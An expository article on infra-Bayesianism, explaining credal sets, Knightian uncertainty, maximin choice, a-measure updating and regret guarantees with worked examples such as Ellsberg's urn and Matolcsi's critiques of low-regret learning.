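# Infra-Bayesianism and the cost of worst-case robustness when no adversary is present

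## What problem was infra-Bayesianism built to solve?

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions in a world too complicated for it to describe exactly. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), and Alexander Appel began it in 2020. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution over what might happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions, with no probabilities assigned to the distributions themselves, and the agent picks the course of action that does best in the worst case the set allows. Kosoy and Appel made this change to address a gap in the theory of Bayesian learning.

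### The Bayesian agent

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete probabilistic account of how the world responds to the agent's actions. Its prior is a set of weights on these hypotheses that add up to one. After each observation, the agent applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescaling the weights to add up to one again. To choose an action, it calculates the expected reward of each option under each hypothesis, averages these rewards across hypotheses by weight, and takes the option with the highest average.

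Suppose an unfamiliar slot machine pays out one dollar on either 80% or 30% of pulls, and the agent gives each possibility a weight of 0.5. A pull is then worth 55 cents on average, so the agent prefers a familiar machine that pays one dollar on 60% of pulls. The agent then sees a stranger win on the unfamiliar machine. The weight on 80% rises to about 0.73, the value of a pull rises to about 66 cents, and the agent switches.

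This procedure cannot add an entry to the list. If the unfamiliar machine pays on 10% of pulls, or whenever the casino's owner chooses, the agent will always divide its belief between 80% and 30%.

### Realizability, and why it fails

Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and has a prior probability above zero. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), which opens the current introduction to the theory, also gives the assumption's older name, a grain of truth. If the assumption holds and the agent sticks to one policy (a rule for acting on what it has seen so far), a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins guarantees that its predictions end up close to the real probabilities. Even then, the agent can stay wrong about what would have happened had it acted differently.

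If the prior gives the true environment zero probability, the prior is misspecified and the guarantee no longer holds. In 2021, Kosoy said on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, that statisticians can recover some guarantees by assuming that the world is ergodic, meaning roughly that it settles into a stable statistical pattern. She thinks this assumption is too strong to be useful, because the physical universe reaches such a pattern only at its heat death.

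An agent can't put every possible environment on its list of hypotheses, because the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory rule that out, as Gelb notes. It has to start with a smaller class and hope that the truth is in it, which is unlikely for an agent in the physical world. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that an exact description of the world would need an astronomically large number of states, and that the world's computational complexity far exceeds the agent's own. The agent has to compute with each of its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent, while the world contains the agent and much else.

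Self-reference makes the problem worse, because an agent with a perfect prediction of its own next move could do the opposite. Other agents raise the same difficulty. A powerful agent may be able to hold a complete model of a weaker one, but two agents of similar power usually cannot each hold a complete model of the other, because each model would have to contain a model of its owner. Kosoy mentioned one known workaround on AXRP, called reflective oracles, but she considers it fragile because the agents must agree beforehand on which oracle and what kind of prior to use.

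A reader's comment under Gelb's post raises a fair doubt about the argument from complexity. Suppose a learner must find out which of two functions is labelling graphs (networks of points and lines). One returns the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another, and the other returns the size of the largest group with no joins at all. Both are very hard to compute, but the learner can tell them apart by asking for the label of a single graph in which every point joins every other. The first function would return the total number of points, and the second would return one. So a learner can sometimes identify a hypothesis that it could never simulate. A reply in the same thread grants this but calls it mostly immaterial, for a reason that seems right and is enough for the argument: it is extremely implausible that anyone could write down a class of hypotheses that an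 agent can feasibly learn and that also contains an exact description of the universe.

The harm done by a list with no true hypothesis varies, because a wrong hypothesis can be close enough to the truth to act on. Gelb gives one example where this happens and another where the predictions never become accurate.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (August 2020), Diffractor (Appel's forum name) and Vanessa proposed assuming only that the environment has some easy-to-compute properties, rather than that the whole environment is easy to compute. They proposed looking for an agent that can find and exploit those properties.

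Suppose the world is an endless string of bits. One hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is zero. This leaves the odd-numbered bits unconstrained, and they could follow a pattern that no computer could compute. Infra-Bayesianism calls a partial constraint like this a law. An agent can put ordinary prior weights on many laws at once, and it can learn that one of them holds without ever learning the whole truth about the world.

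Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, objected that a Bayesian could average over all the distributions that obey the law and carry on as before. Much of the case for infra-Bayesianism depends on Kosoy's reply, which was that the average is itself one distribution, with a definite probability for every odd-numbered bit. It is also fairly simple, because the agent has to compute it. Averaging therefore brings back the assumption the agent was trying to drop, that the whole world is simple enough to compute.

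*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy's master's thesis (2024), gives a more everyday example of a law. A computer sets the traffic lights in a small town where residents drive to the beach or to the cinema. The expected number of leisure trips is stable, and the computer can learn it. The split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and the light settings, and the model does not predict it.

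### Uncertainty without a probability

Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for cases like the odd-numbered bits, where the agent has no grounds to assign a single probability. The standard illustration is an urn of 90 balls that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Thirty of the balls are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a correct bet on its colour wins 90 dollars.

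Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and many of the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both choices. The first implies that black is less likely than red, which has a probability of one third, while the second implies that black is more likely than red.

Kosoy describes a related experiment with two urns, one holding 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holding 100 balls in an unknown mix. Subjects usually put a lower price on a bet on the unknown urn, whichever colour the bet is on. These results show only how people behave, so a Bayesian can still reply that the subjects are making a mistake. The argument from realizability is the better reason to take Knightian uncertainty seriously, because it applies even to an agent that makes no reasoning mistakes.

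A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions that represents one state of belief. For Ellsberg's urn, every distribution in the set gives red a probability of 1/3, while the probability of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3 and yellow gets the rest. "Closed" means that the set includes its end points, and "convex" means that it includes every mixture of its members. Kosoy notes that requiring both is harmless because adding mixtures and end points to a set never changes its worst case.

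The lower expectation of a quantity is its smallest expected value over all the distributions in the credal set. For a credal set *K* and a reward *f*, it is

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_K[f] = \min_{\mu \in K} \mathbb{E}_\mu[f].$$

The bet on red has a lower expectation of 30 dollars. The bet on black has a lower expectation of zero, because the urn may hold no black balls. The bet on "black or yellow" has a lower expectation of 60 dollars, because exactly 60 balls are black or yellow, while "red or yellow" has one of only 30, because there may be no yellow balls. An agent that ranks bets by lower expectation therefore prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", the choices that no single probability distribution could explain.

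Regret measures how well an agent learns. It is the reward a stated benchmark policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. Theorists often study it in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose rewards it does not know at the start. If the best arm gives an average reward of 0.7 per round, an agent that always chose it would expect a total of 70 over 100 rounds. An agent that earns 62 while learning which arm is best has a regret of 8.

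The infra-Bayesian bandit papers compare the agent with the maximin value, which is the most an agent could guarantee itself if it knew each arm's credal set. Suppose that guarantee is 0.4 a round. The agent that earned 62 then beats its benchmark of 40, although it fell 8 short of the best arm. Kosoy calls this a weaker notion of regret, accepted in exchange for a weaker assumption about the world. Appel and Kosoy add that in some families of problems, regret measured against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode, and that comparing with the maximin value avoids this result. But low regret against the maximin value does not bound how far the agent falls behind one that knew its real environment, which may be quite favorable.

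### Where the theory came from

Sets of probabilities are much older than infra-Bayesianism. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) traces them to two books. Isaac Levi's *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) helped establish sets of probability functions as a way to represent belief, and Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) supplied one of the standard foundations for reasoning with them. Kosoy told AXRP that she had read little of this literature when she had the idea. By her account, the main novelty was connecting imprecise probability with reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward.

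The 2020 sequence took five months of work. By their own account, Kosoy came up with almost all the ideas and theorems, and Appel wrote them up and fleshed out the proofs. The sequence also went beyond credal sets to objects that carry extra information, so that an agent that updates on new evidence still follows the plan it would have made beforehand. The sequence is hard to read, and a note at the top warns of obsolete notation and recommends starting with Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead, a five-part exposition from 2025 that builds up from ordinary reinforcement learning.

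The bandit papers applied the framework to problems where an agent's performance can be measured. Kosoy's thesis gave a learning algorithm whose regret against the maximin value grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Appel and Kosoy extended the analysis to a much wider range of problems, including episodic reinforcement learning, but their algorithms are not computationally efficient. In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation, for small problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. Until then, the theory had gone nearly six years with very little experimental evidence about how its agents perform.

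Infra-Bayesians describe worst-case reasoning using an imaginary adversary called Murphy, who chooses the worst environment that the agent's beliefs allow. Kosoy observes that the mathematics is the same as that of a game between two players with opposed interests. Unlike a real opponent, Murphy only represents caution about whatever the agent cannot quantify, and the agent is just as cautious when the world is indifferent to it. Diffractor and Vanessa remark that without an adversary the agent will do better than its guarantee. That is true, but it may still do worse than it could have done with less caution.

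Offered a bet on red or black from Ellsberg's urn, an agent that chooses by lower expectation takes red, which is worth $30 whatever the mix of black and yellow balls. If a hostile dealer left out the black balls, that choice saved the agent $30. If nobody tampered with the urn and it happens to hold 50 black balls, the bet on black was worth $50, and caution cost the agent $20. A Bayesian who treats black and yellow alike would value both bets at $30 and have no reason to prefer either, whereas one with good evidence of the 50 black balls would take black and gain the extra $20. The size of the loss therefore depends on the credal set, the true environment and the agent chosen for comparison. Aryal and colleagues show that their agent matches or beats Bayesian ones in dangerous surroundings, then ask "at what cost?" How much does an agent lose by choosing a worst-case guarantee when the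 worst case does not occur?

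## How does an infra-Bayesian agent choose and update?

An infra-Bayesian agent gives ordinary prior weights to a list of laws and assumes the worst only about what each law leaves open. How much the agent loses by being cautious therefore depends on how much of its uncertainty is about which law holds, which the weights capture, and how much is within the laws themselves.

### The value of a policy

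Formally, a law is a function Λ from policies to credal sets. For a policy π, the set Λ(π) contains every distribution over histories (full records of actions and observations) that the law allows when the agent follows π. Write ζ(Λᵢ) for the prior weight of the *i*-th law and *U* for the total reward. The value of the policy is then

$$V(\pi) = \sum_i \zeta(\Lambda_i)\, \min_{\mu \in \Lambda_i(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_\mu[U],$$

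and the agent picks the policy with the highest value. The minimum is the worst case within one law, and the sum is an ordinary weighted average over laws. With only one law on the list, this is the plain maximin rule.

The *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability*, a companion to the third part of Gelb's exposition, states the same rule in terms of losses, so the worst case is the maximum expected loss and the agent chooses a policy that minimizes it. It also proves that every credal set has a worst member for any continuous loss and that a best policy always exists.

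Suppose someone spreads a rumour that Ellsberg's urn holds exactly 50 black balls. The agent now has two laws, one that allows any mix of black and yellow and a point law on which the rumour is true. If the rumour has weight *w*, the 90-dollar bet on black is worth 50*w* dollars, because the worst case under the first law is an urn with no black balls. The bet on red is worth 30 dollars under both laws. So the agent, though cautious, bets on black when *w* is above 0.6 and on red when it is below.

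If every law is a point law, each credal set has one member and the minimum has nothing to choose from. The formula becomes

$$V(\pi) = \sum_i \zeta(\Lambda_i)\, \mathbb{E}_{\mu_i^\pi}[U],$$

where *μᵢ* with superscript π is the single distribution that the *i*-th law allows under π. This is the Bayesian's expected reward. Aryal and colleagues checked that their program behaves this way. They gave an infra-Bayesian agent the same grid of hypotheses as a Bayesian one, with no Knightian uncertainty, and ran both on four two-armed bandits. With matched random seeds, the two agents' curves coincided exactly. The mathematics already guarantees that result, so the run is a test of the code.

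### What Murphy can and cannot do

Murphy, the imagined opponent, does the minimising in the formula. He sees the agent's policy, then picks one distribution from each law's credal set, but he cannot change the laws' weights. In the rumour example, he can remove every black ball under the first law but can't make that law more probable.

Because Murphy moves second, the value of a randomised plan depends on whether he can predict the coin flip. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin and bets on black if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. Sixty of the 90 balls are black or yellow, and when one of them is drawn, the coin picks its colour half the time. If Murphy can't predict the flip, the plan is worth 30 dollars whatever the mix, although either bet alone has a guaranteed value of zero.

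This works only if the coin is independent of the ball, which Diffractor and Vanessa do not assume. In their version the agent chooses only among deterministic policies, and to randomise it must send a request to a random number generator in the environment, which might be biased, insecure or missing. If the agent's law doesn't specify how the coin and the ball are related, Murphy can make a yellow ball turn up whenever the coin lands heads, and the guarantee is zero again.

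### Mixtures and unions

An infra-Bayesian agent can combine hypotheses in two ways, which Aryal and colleagues call classical and Knightian mixtures, and these lead to different choices. In a classical mixture, the agent takes a weighted average over the hypotheses. A Knightian mixture is an unweighted union of sets, which the agent values by its worst member.

An agent might have two point hypotheses about the urn, one with 50 black and 10 yellow balls and the other with 10 black and 50 yellow. In a classical mixture with equal weights, the bet on black is worth 30 dollars, the same as red. If the first hypothesis has a weight of 0.7, black is worth 38 dollars and the agent chooses it. In the union, black is worth its worst-case value, 10 dollars, so the agent chooses red. The union has no weights for evidence to change, so even if evidence favors the first hypothesis, the agent keeps choosing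 red as long as both hypotheses remain in the union.

The two operations can be nested, as in the formula for *V*, which has sets inside and weights outside. An agent that refuses exact probabilities for the odd-numbered bits of a string can still put them on laws, because a law can be true without describing the world completely. The agent might begin with a prior over complete descriptions of the world that it could never compute with, then replace each description with a simpler law that the description satisfies. Its new list may well include a useful law that the world obeys, even though the true complete description is probably not on it.

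Putting weights on everything would bring back the assumption of a simple world. It could also let a bad guess about the odd bits ruin what the agent learns about the even ones, as Kosoy told Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a later episode of AXRP. Suppose that 60% of the even bits are zero and a third of the odd bits are one, all independently. A Bayesian has two hypotheses. The first is right about the even bits but treats the odd ones as fair coin flips, while the second is right about the odd bits but treats the even ones as fair. On average, each odd bit lowers the log odds of the first hypothesis against the second by about 0.057, and each even bit raises them by only about 0.020. The Bayesian therefore becomes nearly certain of the second hypothesis and treats the even bits as fair coin flips, even though 60% of them are zero.

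Adding a third hypothesis that gets both facts right would fix the problem for this Bayesian, but not for one facing odd bits too complex to compute. A law about only the even bits avoids the problem, because the reward it guarantees does not depend on the odd bits.

### The axioms behind the worst case

Economists had a justification for maximin choice long before 2020. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler worked out which preferences amount to ranking gambles by their lower expectation. Their gambles, called acts, assign a lottery to each state of the world, so two acts can be mixed in proportions α and 1 − α.

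Four of their six axioms are fairly routine, while the other two are more distinctive. Under the routine axioms, the agent can rank any two acts, and its ranking is transitive. Small enough changes in the proportions of a mixture do not overturn a strict preference. An act that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. The agent is not indifferent between all acts.

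*Certainty independence* concerns mixing with a sure thing. If the agent prefers act *f* to act *g*, and *c* is an act with the same outcome in every state, then

$$f \succ g \iff \alpha f + (1-\alpha)c \succ \alpha g + (1-\alpha)c \quad \text{for } 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

Standard expected utility has a stronger axiom, in which *c* can be any act. Ellsberg's urn shows why Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened it. The bet on red is worth 30 dollars and the bet on black is worth zero. Mixing each half and half with a sure 40 dollars makes them worth 35 and 20, so the order stays the same. Mixing each with the bet on yellow instead makes the red mixture worth 15 dollars and the black mixture worth 30, so the order flips. The bet on yellow does best when the urn has the fewest black balls, which is when the bet on black does worst, so it hedges the bet on black in a way that a sure payment can't.

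*Uncertainty aversion* is the axiom that hedging never hurts:

$$f \sim g \implies \alpha f + (1-\alpha)g \succeq f.$$

For example, the agent is indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow, each worth zero, but it prefers to toss a coin to choose between them, which is worth 30 dollars.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all six axioms exactly when there is a utility function and a closed convex set of distributions such that the agent ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over the set. This credal set is unique and is derived from the agent's choices. The theorem doesn't connect it to evidence, so two agents who have seen the same data can satisfy every axiom with very different sets.

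The axioms also won't persuade anyone who doubts that caution is rational, because one of them, uncertainty aversion, comes close to assuming that it is. Reversing that axiom gives an agent that ranks acts by their best case. Kosoy argued for the minimum to Filan on the grounds that it gives a guarantee. If the true environment is anywhere in the convex set, the agent's expected reward is at least the minimum, whereas it could fall below a best-case value. This seems the better argument, since it doesn't depend on anyone's preferences among gambles.

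### When conditioning goes wrong

The 1989 axioms cover a single choice. An agent that learns over time also needs a rule for updating its beliefs, and the obvious rule fails.

In the urn example, a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, so values are chances of winning. Bet A wins on red or yellow, and bet B wins on black or yellow. A guarantees a 1/3 chance of winning and B guarantees 2/3, so the agent chooses B. The dealer then draws a ball, looks at it, and announces that it is not yellow.

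The obvious rule is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in the credal set separately. In the worst case for A, the urn holds 60 black balls and the chance of red is still 1/3. In the worst case for B, the urn holds no black balls, so the drawn ball must be red and B is certain to lose. The guaranteed chances of winning are now 1/3 for A and 0 for B, so the agent wants to switch to A, even though the announcement only ruled out yellow, which would have won either bet.

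Updating this way loses information about how probable each distribution made the announcement and what the bet would have won if the ball had been yellow. "Not yellow" had a probability of only 1/3 if the urn had no black balls, but was certain if it had 60. In the urn with no black balls, B now looks hopeless, but before the announcement it had a 2/3 chance of winning, all of it from yellow balls.

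Diffractor and Vanessa's first requirement for updating was dynamic consistency, meaning that the agent still wants to carry out the plan it judged best beforehand. They could find no good update rule for plain sets of environments, so they added data to each distribution.

### A-measures and the update

An a-measure is a pair (*λμ*, *b*), where *μ* is a probability distribution, *λ* is a scale factor of zero or more, and *b* is a constant of zero or more. Its value for a reward function *f* is

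$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b.$$

The scale *λ* records how well the distribution predicted what the agent has seen, and the constant *b* records reward from possibilities already ruled out. An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that the agent evaluates by its worst member. The urn agent starts with a credal set, the special case in which every *λ* is 1 and every *b* is 0. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* uses the newer names "contributions" and "supracontributions" for objects that go beyond credal sets.

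Suppose the agent observes an event *L*, and let *g* be the reward its plan would have earned on the branches that *L* excludes. The first step restricts each measure to *L*. It deletes the probability of everything that did not happen and does not scale up the remainder. The second step moves the expected reward of the deleted part into the constant. Together they turn each a-measure into a new one:

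$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu\,1_L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-1_L)\,g]\big),$$

where 1 with subscript *L* equals one if *L* happened and zero otherwise.

In the urn example, *L* is "not yellow" and *g* is 1, because A and B both win on yellow. We need to follow only the two extreme mixes. Aryal and colleagues use the same shortcut in their program, which stores only the corner points of an infradistribution. The first two steps send straight lines to straight lines, so they never create a new corner.

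| Mix in the urn | Left on red | Left on black | Constant *b* | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No black balls | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 60 black balls | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Worst case | | | | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The value of A is the amount left on red plus *b*, and the value of B is the amount left on black plus *b*. A's worst case is still 1/3 and B's is still 2/3, as before the announcement, so the agent stays with B.

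The third step, renormalisation, puts values back on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *E*(0) be the guaranteed value of winning nothing from here on, and *E*(1) the guaranteed value of winning everything. The agent subtracts *E*(0) from every constant, then divides every measure and constant by *E*(1) − *E*(0). This shifts and rescales the value of every option in the same way, so their order cannot change. In the urn example, *E*(0) is already 0 and *E*(1) is 1, so renormalisation changes nothing.

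For an ordinary Bayesian, who has a single distribution, renormalisation gives the same result as Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent knows that the urn holds 30 balls of each colour. After "not yellow", its a-measure has 1/3 on red, 1/3 on black, and a constant of 1/3. Subtracting the constant and dividing by 2/3 makes both bets worth 1/2. The constant, which is the reward from the yellow branch, cancels because it adds the same amount to every option. When an agent has several distributions, each has its own constant, and the constants help determine which distribution is worst for a given bet.

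The agent updates a prior over laws with a version of Bayes' rule. It multiplies each law's weight by that law's *E*(1) − *E*(0), then rescales the weights to add up to one. For a point law, this difference is the probability of the observation. For other laws, it measures how much the agent's payoff after the observation can affect its guarantee, and it can depend on *g*. For example, suppose an agent gives equal weights to Ellsberg's law and to the point law with 30 balls of each colour. If the bets win on yellow, hearing "not yellow" raises the weight of Ellsberg's law from 0.5 to 0.6. If the bets lose on yellow, it lowers the weight to 1/3. So these weights are not pure degrees of belief. A law's weight drops to zero if nothing the agent does from now on can affect the guarantee under that law, even if the law is true.

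Infradistributions also allow behaviour that credal sets rule out. If an agent has a credal set and values each dollar equally, it is always optimal for it to stake either everything or nothing on a bet. Suppose instead that its infradistribution has two a-measures, one with a scale of 3 on outcome 0 and the other with a scale of 1 on outcome 1, both with *b* = 0. If the agent has 50 cents and can bet at even odds, its best choice is to stake 25 cents on outcome 1, for a guaranteed value of 75 cents. Such preferences violate certainty independence, so the full theory covers more agents than the 1989 theorem does.

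Kosoy told Filan that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already considered an equivalent of this update rule, which they described as partial orders over policies. Kosoy and Appel added the mathematics of a-measures.

### What consistency buys, and what the agent must remember

An agent that conditions each distribution separately has a reason to avoid free information. Suppose the prize is 90 dollars. With no announcement, the agent would hold bet B, which has a guaranteed value of 60 dollars. If it hears whether the ball is yellow, it will switch to A whenever the answer is no, so its overall plan amounts to bet A, which has a guaranteed value of 30 dollars. An agent that foresees this switch would pay up to 30 dollars to avoid hearing the announcement. The infra-Bayesian agent has no such motive, because it can still follow any plan that was available without the announcement, and it will carry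 out whichever plan looked best at the start. This assumes that the announcement is free and doesn't affect which ball the dealer draws.

The agent keeps B because it judges whole plans, and B wins two-thirds of all draws whatever the mix of balls. If the urn holds no black balls, for example, B loses every time the dealer says "not yellow" but wins on every yellow ball, which is two-thirds of all draws. B may still seem a strange choice to someone who considers only the present, when the ball is known not to be yellow and B cannot win if the urn holds no black balls. A critic who thinks that only outcomes that are still possible should count will reject the agent's reasoning, and must then accept either the reversal or some other way of choosing.

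The agent also has to keep track of what it would have done. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands, then says "heads" or "tails". In one environment, COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in.

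When the coin lands heads, the agent's best answer depends on what it would have said on tails. If it looks only at the heads branch, either answer might earn 0 or 1, so it has no reason to prefer one. Suppose it would have said "tails" on tails. The tails branch was then worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. With those constants added, "heads" guarantees 0.25 and "tails" guarantees 0.5, so the agent should say "tails". If it would have mistakenly said "heads" on tails, the constants are 0 and 0.25. "Heads" then guarantees 0.25 and "tails" guarantees 0, so the agent should say "heads".

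In some problems the dependence also runs the other way. In counterfactual mugging, which *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for 100 dollars. On heads it pays the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. A plan to pay has an expected value of 4,950 dollars, but an agent that sees tails and stops considering the heads branch will refuse. Diffractor and Vanessa express such problems as sets of ordinary environments, one for each possible prediction. They add a rule that the agent receives an enormous reward, called "Nirvana", if it ever acts against the prediction. Murphy chooses the worst environment for the agent, so he avoids those where the prediction is wrong, and the agent can plan as if the predictor were accurate.

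Each a-measure summarizes these lost branches in a single number, *b*, so the agent doesn't have to store them. But the agent must calculate *b* each time an observation rules out a branch, which requires a plan for that branch and an estimate of the utility the plan would have produced there under each distribution the agent still holds.

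## What does worst-case evaluation protect against?

This bookkeeping keeps the agent on the plan with the best worst-case value. The agent then has a guarantee that holds in every environment that obeys the laws the agent assumes, no matter what determines the details those laws leave open.

### The guarantee

Suppose the agent follows a policy π, and Λ is one of its laws. Let *μ*\* be the distribution over histories that the real environment produces under π. If Λ allows *μ*\*, then

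$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu^*}[U] \;\geq\; \min_{\mu \in \Lambda(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_\mu[U].$$

The agent's expected reward is at least the law's lower expectation for the policy it follows. Kosoy told Filan that she uses the minimum because it gives this guarantee. The bound is the same whether the details of the environment come from chance, a careless programmer or an enemy who has read the agent's code.

The bound is on an expected value, so an unlucky run can still fall below it. It also applies to the policy the agent chose, which may not be the safest one under the true law. In the rumour example, an agent that gives the rumour a weight of 0.7 bets on black, which it values at 35 dollars. If the rumour is false and the urn holds no black balls, the agent wins nothing, although red would have been worth 30 dollars.

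So only an agent with a single law can count on that law's maximin value from the start. An agent with several laws has to learn its way there. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe the learning problem as a game. Before play begins, an adversary fixes the true law *h*\*. In each round the learner picks an arm *x*, the adversary picks any distribution that *h*\* allows for that arm, and the learner sees an outcome *y* from that distribution and collects the reward *r*(*x*, *y*). The regret over *T* rounds is

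$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t)\Big], \qquad V^* = \max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[r(x,y)].$$

If the regret grows more slowly than *T*, the learner's average reward will eventually be close to *V*\* or above it, even against an adversary that changes its choice every round and reacts to everything the learner has done. An environment can obey several laws at once, and Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret on all of them benefits from the one with the strongest guarantee. For example, if an arm's average reward per round is never below 0.5, the arm also satisfies the law "at least 0.3", but the learner can still expect about 0.5.

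Learning theorists also have a more ambitious guarantee, called agnostic, which assumes nothing about the environment and only requires the learner to do nearly as well as the best policy in some fixed class. Kosoy and Pathak explain why this rarely works outside simple prediction tasks. In bandit problems, regret grows with the square root of the number of policies in the class, which makes the guarantee useless for a large class, and for infinite classes there are impossibility results. Assuming a law is a compromise between assuming nothing and assuming realizability.

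This inequality covers three different threats. First, the world may be too complex to model. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that can predict how objects move but not how people behave. Second, something may choose the evidence to mislead the agent. In another of their examples, traders study an AI system's past trades and profit at its expense. Third, the environment may respond to the agent's policy itself, whether or not it is hostile, as human drivers do when they anticipate how a self-driving car will behave.

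### Patterns that no hypothesis contains

The usual example of a world too complex to model is a string whose even bits follow a rule but whose odd bits don't. A theorem about such strings is more favourable to Bayesians than the infra-Bayesian literature might suggest. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) studied Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian predictor that considers every program that could be printing the string and gives shorter programs more weight. If a computable distribution generates the string, the predictions converge to the true probabilities. This convergence result doesn't apply when each even bit copies the odd bit before it and the odd bits are not computable. The pattern is obvious to a person, but whether Solomonoff induction would also find it was an open question for six years.

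The answer depends on whether the predictor rescales its probabilities at each step so that they add up to one. The original version does not. It assigns some probability to the string ending, because some programs halt or loop forever without printing another bit. Lattimore and colleagues proved that on certain strings this probability does not converge to zero, and the probability of the correct even bit fails to converge to one. The rescaled version avoids this problem and learns any pattern that a computable rule can predict, provided that the rule always either answers or explicitly abstains and is never wrong when it answers.

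So the even-bits problem is not simply a failure of Bayesian reasoning, since Kosoy's Bayesian, who ended up treating biased even bits as fair, had only two hypotheses. But no computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and the theorem's proof gives no rate of convergence. The theorem also leaves open what happens if the even bits are, say, zero only 60% of the time and the odd bits are uncomputable. David Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, conjectures that the predictor would still learn the 60%, but expects this to be hard to prove.

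Worst-case evaluation fixes this problem if the agent's list includes a law that gives each even bit a 60% chance of being zero. Suppose the agent earns a dollar for each even bit it guesses correctly. Under that law, it is guaranteed 60 cents per guess on average if it always guesses zero.

Matolcsi's own examples are harder to repair. He disputes the hope that a learner with low regret on a broad class of hypotheses will also behave sensibly outside it. In one example, an agent has two actions, one with no loss and one with a loss of 1 each time, and neither affects what it observes. The agent considers only bandit hypotheses, under which each observation is an independent draw. It keeps taking the action with loss 1 as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, and switches permanently to the other action once the pattern breaks.

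This policy is silly, but it has very low regret on every hypothesis in the class. The agent takes the costly action twice on average if the observations are fair coin flips, and at most about 2.2 times on average under any bandit. In a world that really does alternate, the agent loses 1 in every round forever. A little noise would not prevent this, because the policy could tolerate a few breaks in the pattern and still have low regret.

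Matolcsi concedes that the example is contrived, and he leaves open why anyone would end up with such an agent. A Bayes-optimal agent would avoid this mistake under two mild conditions: all its hypotheses agree that actions don't affect observations, and at least one gives every finite sequence of observations a nonzero probability. Such an agent never takes an action that is worse than another whatever happens. The example counts against low regret as a standard of good behaviour, and infra-Bayesian learning theory relies on the same kind of standard.

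Replacing the bandit hypotheses with laws doesn't help by itself. Suppose the agent now loses 3 when it observes a 1 and nothing when it observes a 0. Each law specifies only an interval for the probability of a 1, and that interval is the same whatever the agent does. To keep the alternation going for long, Murphy needs enough control to produce near-certain zeros and near-certain ones in turn. With that much control, he could instead show a 1 in every round, and the agent would lose 3 each time. Under alternation it loses only 2.5 a round, 1.5 from the observations and 1 from the wasted action. The silly behaviour therefore never shows up in the worst case, and the policy still has low regret under every law.

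The guarantee holds throughout. The agent loses 2.5 a round when the worst case was 3, and it could have lost 1.5.

A broader class of environments removes this particular flaw, for Bayesians as well. Matolcsi considers environments with finitely many hidden states, in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. Such an environment can easily produce an alternating sequence, but not one with a 1 at every square-free position and a 0 elsewhere. (A number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it, which is true of about 61% of numbers.) Every hypothesis in the class gives a long stretch of this sequence a vanishingly small probability, so a low-regret Bayesian learner can respond to it in the same silly way. This is a danger because such a sequence is highly regular and might well turn up in the real world.

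Laws do better here. For example, a law that needs only finitely many states can require a 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9 and leave the rest open. With the same payoffs as before, Murphy could show a 1 at every open position, which is two thirds of all positions, and the agent would lose 2 a round. If he showed the square-free sequence instead, the agent would lose about 1.82 a round from observations and another 1 from wasted actions, or 2.82 in total. Because this loss is larger, the silly policy has a regret of about 0.82 a round under this law, and no low-regret learner whose hypotheses include this law can follow it.

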